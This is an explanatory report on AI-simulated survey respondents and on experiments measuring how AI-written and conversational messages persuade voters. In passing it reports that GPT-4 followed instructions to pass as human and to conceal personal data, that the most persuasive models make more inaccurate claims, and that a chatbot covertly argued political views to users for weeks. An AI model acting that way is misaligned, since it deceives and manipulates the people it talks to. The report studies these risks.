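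The questions differ between tests, so the table does not show a trend. Verasight designed the last test to give the idea its best chance. Morris and colleagues took 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each possible answer. The system missed by 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on Trump approval, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. It missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about a recent American strike in Venezuela.

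The system did best on the two questions that pollsters ask constantly, which a campaign could answer from published polls. It also needed 15,000 interviews, which would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. Increasing the number of AI respondents from 500 to 5,000 only cut the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a model's consistent mistakes.

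Politicians should be easier to imitate than voters, because they have public records and parties to follow. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave four open models short profiles of 710 members of the parliament and speeches from the debates. The models then predicted 27,770 individual decisions in 47 votes from 2024. The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1, which accounts for both the votes a model missed and those it wrongly predicted for each type of vote.

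That result is less impressive than it looks because 77% of the real votes were in favour, so predicting "in favour" every time scores 0.666. The model beat this and correctly predicted a political group's majority position 86% of the time. But it almost never predicted an abstention, and it was least accurate for the groups furthest to the left and right.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) used small open models to simulate elections in seven countries, including a large but crude simulation for Britain. It gave the voters an income, a religion, a locality and a usual party. For Britain, both Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b put the wrong party first, even though the voters had been told the previous national vote shares. The comparison figures come from a 2023 dataset, so the test concerns an election before 2024.

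### Do partisan personas exaggerate?

Several tests found that a persona with a party label follows that party's views too closely. Bang and colleagues gave models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real people from three American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real one, and opinions within each party were too uniform. GPT-6.1-Sol, a newer and stronger model that the team ran in October 2026, did worst on both measures. The spread of opinion within its simulated parties was only 41% of the real spread. The comparison is a little unfair to it because it answered every question in one go at a low reasoning setting, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

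Results depend heavily on how the personas are described. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) measured how much more warmly personas rated their own party than the other one, and compared this gap with the American National Election Studies. Personas with a full partisan description exaggerated the gap. Deleting the one line about their feelings towards the parties made it match the survey, and deleting more made it too small. A campaign that uses personas because it has no survey cannot tell which description is right.

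Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave ordinary tweets almost the same average rating, about 3.4. On tweets that used loaded language, name-calling, slogans or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average fell to 2.4 while the right-leaning average stayed at 3.4. The gap was smaller for news articles. The study shows that a single word in a persona's description can decide how a model rates an attack message, but it had no human ratings, so it cannot show that real people differ less.

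By contrast, the June 2026 Verasight test produced simulated Democrats and Republicans who were not partisan enough. One likely reason is that the system estimated each profile's party, ideology and past vote separately, which would produce some odd combinations and pull both groups towards the middle. A campaign therefore cannot fix its personas by reducing their partisanship by a standard amount, because the direction of the error depends on how the campaign built them.

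### Averaging, flattery and stereotyping

Averaging means that a model gives the typical answer where real people would give a range of answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 similar voters support a policy. A model that picks the most likely answer for each voter will report 100 supporters. This can make each group too uniform and the differences between groups too large. Morris's 2025 prompt called for the answer "most likely given the question and persona".

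*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that when people rated their interest in politics, 35% chose the most common answer, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini and 89% for GPT-5-mini. Averaging can also happen across a whole population. Morris and Leff found that models made rare answers too common and common answers too rare, so two answers that were really 50 points apart came out about 41 points apart.

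An obvious remedy is to make the model answer more randomly, which restores some variety but makes each persona less consistent. Bang and colleagues found that real people who answered the same question ten days apart moved to the other side of the scale 8% of the time. Personas with the usual remedies did so 15% to 18% of the time. A campaign that questioned these personas before and after a speech would see their opinions change even if the speech had no effect.

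The team's own method gives each persona fixed quirks, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate change than others with the same politics. The method made the open models more realistic, but the results with GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed.

Models tend to flatter and agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Novelli and colleagues warn that this fills a simulated focus group with moderate, agreeable opinions and creates a consensus that real people would not reach. There are hints of it in the European Parliament study. Without any persona, the best model supported 43 of the 47 proposals. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite, it supported only 32, so it was partly following whatever it had just read. Sycophancy may also explain why Ipsos's personas felt warmly towards MPs they had not voted for, though five answers are too few to be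 sure.

Stereotyping means reading too much into a trait, as with Morris's Black respondents and Ipsos's Chloe. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found weaknesses in predicting the views of subgroups, which sellers of synthetic respondents often present as a strength. Stereotypes can also be national. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reached that conclusion using the European Social Survey, which covers many countries. A British campaign risks getting a persona of a Great Yarmouth voter that mainly describes Britain in general.

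*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, a 2024 study by James Bisbee and four co-authors, found that ChatGPT's answers shifted with minor changes in wording, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

### A matrix for deciding when to simulate

Simulation may still be useful for some purposes, so Novelli and colleagues ask what a party can safely do with personas as they are. Their decision matrix, published in April 2026, lists three things to consider in order.

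Some focus groups are run to find out how people make sense of politics by talking to each other, which the paper calls Mode 1. Others are run to choose between options, such as three versions of a slogan, which it calls Mode 2.

Risk is the damage a wrong answer would do. At R0 the results are used only for learning within the office. At R1 they affect real but reversible decisions, such as how to schedule events or what to put on canvassers' answer cards. At R2 a mistake could spread widely, as with paid advertising or targeting.

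Grounding has five levels. G0 is a model with a character sketch, G1 adds data about real people, and G2 adds a quick check with real people. At G3, the group includes both humans and AI participants. G4 is a fully human focus group in which AI only assists.

| Purpose | R0, internal | R1, reversible | R2, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options | G0 to G1 | G1 to G2 | At least G2, plus tests on real people before release |
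| Understanding how voters form their views | G4 | G4 | G4 |

Three tasks show how this works.

- **A press officer has 20 headlines for a housing leaflet and wants to discard the weakest 15.** This is a choice between options, and nobody outside the office sees the result, so it is R0. A simple persona is enough.
- **The party wants to spend heavily on adverts aimed at one segment of private renters.** This is still a choice between options, but paid advertising is R2. Personas can help decide which adverts to test, as long as real people have corrected them. The party must then try the adverts on real renters, in focus groups or an experiment, before it buys the space.
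- **The party wants to know why people who used to vote for it have stopped.** The aim is to learn how voters explain themselves, so the matrix requires a human focus group at every level of risk. It forbids the simulation even for a private discussion that nobody will act on.

The last answer is strict because a party learns from a focus group by watching people change their wording, fall silent or discover that they agree with a stranger. A simulated group can only repeat patterns that the model already has, so it is least useful for finding a reason the party has not thought of. Ipsos's project would pass as an R0 trial of how manifestos read, but under the matrix, a party could not use those personas to discover what undecided voters want.

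The matrix treats grounding as a guide to reliability, but Verasight found that more information about each respondent sometimes made answers worse. Verasight's tests suggest that the subject of the question matters at least as much as grounding. The matrix has no row for subject, although the paper warns against relying on simulation after a scandal or a change of leader. The boundary at R1 is also unclear. The matrix allows G1 there, but in the paper's worked example a party at R1 finds G1 insufficient and goes to live groups.

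That example shows another risk. An imaginary party tests messages A, B and C on personas, which rank A first, B second and C a distant third. The party then tests A and B on real swing voters, who prefer B, so it avoids the mistake of choosing A. But it has rejected C based only on the simulation. If the personas were as wrong about C as Verasight's were about zoning, nobody would find out. A party could guard against this by testing one rejected draft, chosen at random, on real people each time.

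### Privacy and governance

Simulation can spare people from being asked for their political opinions, but building well-grounded systems requires personal data. Higher-stakes uses call for more grounding, which usually requires more data and therefore stronger protection. Novelli and colleagues want parties to get explicit consent where the law requires it, collect as little data as possible, and remove or disguise identities. They also want participants in groups that mix humans and AI to know about the AI in advance. They would allow a party to delay disclosure only in exceptional cases, after an independent review, with an immediate debriefing and a chance for participants to stop any further use of the data.

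Their safeguards inside the party are fairly practical:

- Staff should record how they designed each simulation.
- The team that commissions a simulation should not be the team that interprets it.
- Somebody should have the power to demand a different simulation or a human focus group.
- Outsiders should audit high-stakes uses.
- Internal reports should label simulated results, and the party should never present them to the public as real opinion.

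Their list of banned uses also includes disinformation refined on simulated groups.

The authors admit that someone has to enforce the bans, and the same is true of most of the safeguards. The British parties' record is not reassuring, since the regulator's audits found basic data protection failures even where the law was already binding. A faction that wants a particular answer has no reason to invite an independent challenge. Still, party members and journalists could hold a party to written rules.

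### When politicians repeat simulated opinion

Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about the effect on public debate, as well as any one campaign's mistakes. In her interview with Karpas, she argues that political leaders help decide which stories and issues the public thinks about. If they take their idea of the public from a model and repeat it in speeches, something artificial becomes central to public debate, and people may then adjust to a majority that never existed.

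On the zoning question, for example, a politician with Verasight's simulated poll could truthfully say that the research found 59% in favour of limiting the rules, though the figure among real people was 28%. Nobody who heard the claim would know that the simulated poll had no undecided respondents. Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, objects to simulated polling itself on democratic grounds, and recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews one representative citizen instead of holding an election.

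Real polls provide some protection, because journalists would soon notice if a party's figures on a prominent question did not match anybody else's. The danger is therefore greatest where nobody else is polling, such as in a council ward, among a small segment of voters or on a new policy. In these conditions, synthetic respondents have also done worst, or nobody has tested them. Human focus groups can mislead leaders too. Novelli and colleagues cite evidence that factions in the Labour Party leaked or selected findings to suit themselves.

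Campaigners and pollsters still have reasons to use the tools, mainly to save time and money. Allen Porter's *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), in the American trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, describes a manager who wants to know by breakfast what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. Porter accepts that a model's prediction may be useful, but points out that no voter gave the answer. Porter also argues that a plausible answer is more dangerous than a ridiculous one because nobody questions it. Irvin thinks personas could help show how people might first react to a manifesto and whether its story reaches different audiences. Morris and Leff would accept simulated data for piloting polls on familiar political subjects.

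These limited uses mostly avoid Stromer-Galley's problem, provided that a test with real people follows and the simulated figures stay out of speeches. Keeping to these limits is hard during a campaign. A simulation is much quicker than a focus group, so even a well-meaning strategist under pressure will tend to choose it. Novelli and colleagues expect parties that do this for several elections to lose the skill of running and interpreting human focus groups, including the ability to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Those parties would then have fewer people able to notice when the simulated voters were wrong.

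## Experiments on whether AI-tailored messages persuade

The case for sorting voters and testing drafts on personas is that a message written for a particular reader should persuade better than one written for everybody. Researchers test this with randomised experiments. They pick some participants at random to read a message, then compare their opinions with those of participants who did not read it. The difference is the persuasion effect, the average change in opinion that the message causes.

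An experiment needs three groups to measure the value of tailoring: one that reads nothing, one that reads a general message, and one that reads messages tailored to its members. If their average support on a scale from 0 to 100 were 50, 56 and 57, respectively, the general message would have raised support by 6 points and tailoring would have added 1 more.

general effect = average after the general message − average with no message = 6

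tailoring gain = average after the tailored message − average after the general message = 1

Anyone who compares the tailored message only with no message will attribute all 7 points to the voter data, although a competent leaflet written without that data would have produced 6 of them.

### GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured both quantities. They recruited 8,587 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first reported their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and how engaged they were in politics. The researchers chose these attributes partly because campaign databases tend to contain them. They then divided the participants into groups at random.

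| Group | Share of participants | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | No message |
| General message | 16% | About 200 words that GPT-4 wrote to persuade "a person" |
| Accurate tailoring | 64% | About 200 words that GPT-4 wrote after receiving one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's real attributes |
| False tailoring | 10% | The same, but with attributes that were not the reader's |

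GPT-4, then the best publicly available model, wrote each message while the participant waited. It was instructed to pass as human in every group. For the tailored messages, it was also instructed to fit the arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it had their details. Each message argued for one of four positions, and participants then answered five questions about that position.

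People in the false-tailoring group received messages written for somebody else. If tailoring works because the message suits its reader, these messages should persuade less than correctly tailored ones. The table shows each message's persuasion effect in points.

| Position | General message | Accurate tailoring | False tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
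| On sanctions against China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| On support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| On renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four combined | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

GPT-4's messages clearly persuaded people, but tailoring them did not help. The general message did better overall, though the difference could be due to chance, and it did clearly better on China and NATO. Tailored messages scored higher only on digital privacy, where the gap could also be due to chance and messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well. Hardly any of the messages changed opinions on renewable energy, perhaps because most people already agreed.

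Based on the published P value, the true gain from tailoring in this experiment was probably between −3.6 and +0.8 points. The "not statistically different" result therefore rules out a large advantage for this method but not a slight one.

Giving GPT-4 more data did not measurably help. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute worked better than another. Hackenburg and Margetts checked whether the effect of the tailored messages differed across six characteristics and found a difference only for age: they persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. That difference may be due to chance, since running more checks makes a chance finding more likely.

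In an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute's website, Hackenburg offered two explanations. One is that tailoring written text is a weak technique, because the same argument for sanctions may work best on nearly everybody. The other is that GPT-4 tailored badly, because models do not reliably predict the views of narrowly defined groups. The paper also attributes the bad tailoring to training on human feedback, which pushes a model towards the most common view in each group, so a message for a Democrat may address a stereotype. Tests of AI personas have found the same averaging and stereotyping.

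Better models might make text tailoring more persuasive if the problem was GPT-4, but not if tailoring is weak in itself. The NATO result suggests that GPT-4 did pick up something real, since accurate tailoring beat false tailoring by a wide margin. Yet the general message did better than either. Tailoring may itself weaken a message if the model uses its 200 words on the angle that seems to suit a retired Catholic plumber and leaves out its strongest argument.

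Two psychologists, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, replied that a null result was to be expected from tailoring messages to ten simple demographic facts, and that psychological traits would have worked better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that their study does not prove tailoring useless, and expected other experiments to find advantages. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns hold this kind of data. The files that voters obtained from British parties also held demographic estimates, but no personality test results.

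### Experiments in which targeting helped

The best earlier evidence for targeting comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), which did not involve AI-written text. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested American policy adverts on survey participants, used machine learning to work out which advert most moved each kind of person, and then showed new participants the advert it picked for them. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, this beat alternatives such as showing everyone the same advert by 70% or more on average. Most of the advantage came from one of the two policies, an immigration bill. On the other, a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone), both targeted and untargeted adverts moved opinion.

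The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where the program chose which policy to raise with each person. Extra data did not help in this experiment either. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute gave as much advantage as targeting on several.

Tappin and colleagues measured how real people responded to each advert before matching adverts to people. GPT-4 had no such measurements, only a list of attributes. A campaign that tests its drafts on AI personas also lacks them, so the 70% figure does not apply to it.

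British evidence comes from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They tailored adverts to openness to experience, a personality trait that separates people who seek out novelty from people who prefer the familiar. In two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, people rated ten real political adverts from Facebook for persuasiveness and took a short personality test. A language model had scored each advert for its appeal to open people. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and subtracted:

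mismatch = |person's openness − advert's openness|

Each additional point of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other. In two further studies of about 800 people each, AI models rewrote the adverts in two versions, one for open readers and one for less open readers. The effect of mismatch fell to 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3. The GPT-3 effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

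Simchon and colleagues call these effects "rather small" but argue that they add up. In their simulation, matching an advert to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advert crossed the middle of a five-point scale, and did not measure whether the adverts changed anyone's political opinions. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, warn that people can like a message more without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

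Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, measured something slightly closer to behaviour by asking participants how much they would give a politician. Participants said they would give more to politicians whose AI-written messages fitted their ideology, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal a participant was.

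Choosing a good advert probably matters more than fitting it to the person. The psychologist Tom Stafford reanalysed data from a personalisation study and reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the differences between adverts were much bigger than the difference personalisation made. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 adverts that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They found it hard to predict which adverts would persuade, so campaigns gain from testing. A party with limited money would therefore probably do better to test ten general leaflets on real voters than to write one untested leaflet for each of ten segments.

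Where personality matching works, warning people about it is a weak defence. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to personality-tailored adverts in three studies, and the tailored adverts kept a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### Debating an opponent who knows your details

A 200-word message is a poor test of tailoring if a model needs several exchanges to use what it knows about a person, and by 2025 researchers were testing conversations instead. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people spend ten minutes debating a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's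 gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers compared the odds that people ended up closer to their opponent's side against a baseline of debates between two people who had no personal information about each other.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Distinguishable from chance? |
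|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81% | Yes |
| GPT-4 without details | +22% | No |
| Human with personal details | −16% | No |

An 81% rise in odds means that if one person debates the informed GPT-4, another debates a human, and one opponent is more persuasive than the other, the more persuasive one is GPT-4 about 64% of the time. This is because odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.81 ÷ 2.81. The figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people.

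The 81% also combines the two questions, because it compares a tailored AI with an untailored human. The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the details and without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04) and attributed much of the effect to personalisation. They withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The correct P value was 0.07. The estimated gain was 49%, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 128%.

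The change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the evidence was about equally thin before and after. Each AI condition had 150 debates, too few to measure a modest gain. The study still suggests that tailoring may help, but it no longer supports the claim that GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. That information also did not detectably change the style of GPT-4's arguments.

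In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also isolated the effect of tailoring, using messages on controversial American issues. The AI messages persuaded people, but neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Tailoring against the other ways to make AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study, measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion. It recruited 76,977 adults in Britain, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

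The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included such details along with age, gender, party and other facts. In the third, they trained another model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. The test was fairly generous to personalisation, because a party almost never has a voter's own account of why they hold a view.

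| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising to the participant | 0.4 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o in place of showing one 200-word message | 2.9 |
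| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The gain of 0.43 is within the range that the 2024 experiment could not rule out. The larger study was able to detect it because it had 76,977 participants, compared with 8,587 in the 2024 experiment. Tailoring appears to help a little, but less than anything else in the table.

One worry about picking among draft replies is that it takes little computing power. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where the safeguards that large companies build into their own products don't apply.

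In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. In the American experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points among people who opposed the candidate. The American effects were probably smaller because opinions of Trump were already largely settled.

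Lin and colleagues concluded that these effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, but the advert figures came from earlier studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots and video directly. In August 2025 they showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advert. That estimate is weaker evidence, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page and the team instead adjusted a figure from an earlier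 study.

A second round in November 2025 tested newer models, arguing against whatever view the participant already held.

| Model | Rise in the share taking the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points |

Chen and colleagues' two rounds of experiments had 19,145 participants in total. The companies' safeguards did almost nothing to stop the experiments. In the November round, only one chatbot, a Claude model, declined to take a side and presented both sides instead.

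The comparison favours chatbots in one respect, because their conversations take longer than a 30-second advert. In the first round, the typical conversation ran to seven turns and included over 600 words from the chatbot. A voter would have to choose to spend that time.

Telling models to argue with facts and evidence worked best in the British study but had no overall advantage here. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Advice on how to make a model persuasive can therefore become outdated when new models are released.

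### Persuasive models make more false claims

A chatbot that persuades by giving people evidence can still manipulate them if that evidence is false.

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from their British conversations and used a model with web access to score each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold.

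Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A voter would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims in a nine-minute conversation with one of the most persuasive models, compared with about one from an average model.

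The messages' persuasive effect does not seem to come from the false claims. When the team told a Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. One training method improved accuracy by about 5 points without reducing persuasion, so the trade-off between the two is not inevitable. Lin and colleagues also found that in all three countries, the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

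A campaign can spread falsehoods without intending to. If staff choose the model or script that moves opinion most, they may be selecting for inaccuracy. A press officer cannot check a chatbot's conversations in advance, as they could a leaflet. Limiting the bot to a list of approved claims would reduce the problem, but it would also remove some of what makes conversation persuasive.

### From points on a scale to votes

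None of these effects can be converted directly into votes. A person who moves from 40 to 46 on a scale of agreement is still mildly opposed. An average rise of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that a few people changed their minds completely. Even someone who switches sides on one issue may vote as before, because they care more about another issue or dislike the leader of the party that shares their new view. Most of the researchers also measured opinions within minutes of the message, among people they had paid to give it their attention.

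In a worked example of how quickly an effect can shrink, a campaign sends a message about a housing policy to 100,000 people. If everyone read it, the general version would raise support for the policy by 6 percentage points and tailoring would add another 0.4, both close to the experimental figures. The example assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month. This is roughly in line with Hackenburg and colleagues, who went back to people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The example's figures for how many people read the message and how many change their vote because of it are invented.

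| Step | General message | Extra from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 read it | 6,000 more supporters | 400 |
| Only one in ten reads it | 600 | 40 |
| 40% of the effect survives a month | 240 | 16 |
| One in ten of those changes their vote | 24 votes | 1.6 votes |

More generally:

votes changed = people reached × share who read × effect on opinion × share that lasts × share who vote on it

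Because the terms multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result. A campaign could do this more easily by sending the message in the last week, when less of the effect has time to fade, than by improving the tailoring. The table also leaves out other parties' messages, which counteract the campaign's. Still, Labour won the London seat of Hendon by 15 votes in 2024, so 24 votes can matter if a campaign knows in advance which seats to target.

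The experiments may miss one benefit of tailoring. Every participant read the message, so the results cannot show whether a tailored subject line or a relevant topic makes people more likely to open it. If tailoring raised readership from 10% to 12% in the example, the total would rise from 24 votes to about 31, a gain four times as large as the one in the table.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much persuasion depends on attention. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot subtly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. A second group used the ordinary chatbot for those eight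 weeks, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the subject. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and had a neutral conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation by 21 points. The hidden argument had less effect mainly because many participants never saw it. They were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw the argument.

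The comparison has limits. The team measured the open conversation's effect only immediately afterwards. In a side experiment on social media, about 60% of a chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. The study also tested a company steering its own assistant, whereas a party would normally approach voters openly. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because outside a survey nobody has to have the conversation. Margetts made the same point about adverts in the 2024 interview, saying that "in general, people prefer shopping to politics."

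### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns also want people to act, and AI has had large effects here, at least on small acts. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults to talk with a model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as signing, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in a second, which used different strategies.

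The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the techniques. The opinion changes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

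So a party that tests draft messages by how much they change opinions may pick the wrong ones for turnout. Voter files are also most useful for getting supporters to act, and a party could use the same support scores to choose whom to visit and whom to contact by chatbot. However, signing a petition on a screen is much easier than going to a polling station, and the participants were again paid to take part.

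### How much this matters in elections

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. It reviews evidence from 2024, when an unusually large share of the world's population had national elections, and finds that the huge effects many people had predicted did not appear and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In a shorter article, *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay call the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". An article in the American magazine Government Technology explains the reasoning behind this view. People who learn something new tend to adjust their beliefs only slightly, and they rarely change their behaviour as a result. Parties already spend enormous sums on persuasion for very small returns, and many other factors affect the result of a national election.

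Field experiments with phone calls, letters and doorstep visits in American general elections have found an average effect on vote choice of about zero. Persuasion has appeared in two rare situations. The first is when campaigns contacted voters early, though the effect faded before polling day. The second is when a campaign faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and also spent heavily on identifying persuadable voters. This second case suggests that data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for choosing what to say.

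Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a large digital advertising campaign aimed at two million voters in the 2020 presidential election. The campaign did not change overall turnout, but it raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Donald Trump. The researchers call even the combined effect modest.

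People who worry more argue that the sceptics' evidence comes mostly from adverts, letters and the AI of 2024, while Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with a 2025 model persuaded people more than an advert did in a direct comparison. They also argue that a chatbot, unlike a human canvasser, can hold thousands of conversations at once, and that averages for the whole public can hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes this last argument about online campaigns that try to discourage chosen groups from voting.

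Much of this disagreement arises because the two camps study different parts of the formula above. The alarming numbers measure the effect on people who take part in a conversation, while the reassuring ones also count the many who ignore the message. The sceptics have the stronger case on elections so far, because no study has shown AI persuasion changing votes at scale. But their case depends on people continuing to ignore political chatbots, which could change. Campaigns held text-message conversations with voters in the 2026 American midterms, and many people already ask general AI assistants about politics without being prompted by a campaign.

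Even then, competition should limit the effect, since rival parties will have the same tools and some of their persuasion will cancel out. Voters may also discount a bot they know belongs to a party, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased. That gives a campaign a motive to hide who runs the bot, and GPT-4 followed instructions to pass as human in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

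The evidence on tailoring is more one-sided and suggests that it adds little. The largest study found a gain of less than half a point. The personality studies that looked more promising did not measure political opinions, and Salvi and colleagues have withdrawn their claim of a significant gain. Newer models may do better, and a campaign that tests messages on real members of each segment, as Tappin and colleagues did, may gain more than one that relies on a model's predictions. Even a tailored message that persuades nobody can insult its reader or contradict what the party has told other groups.

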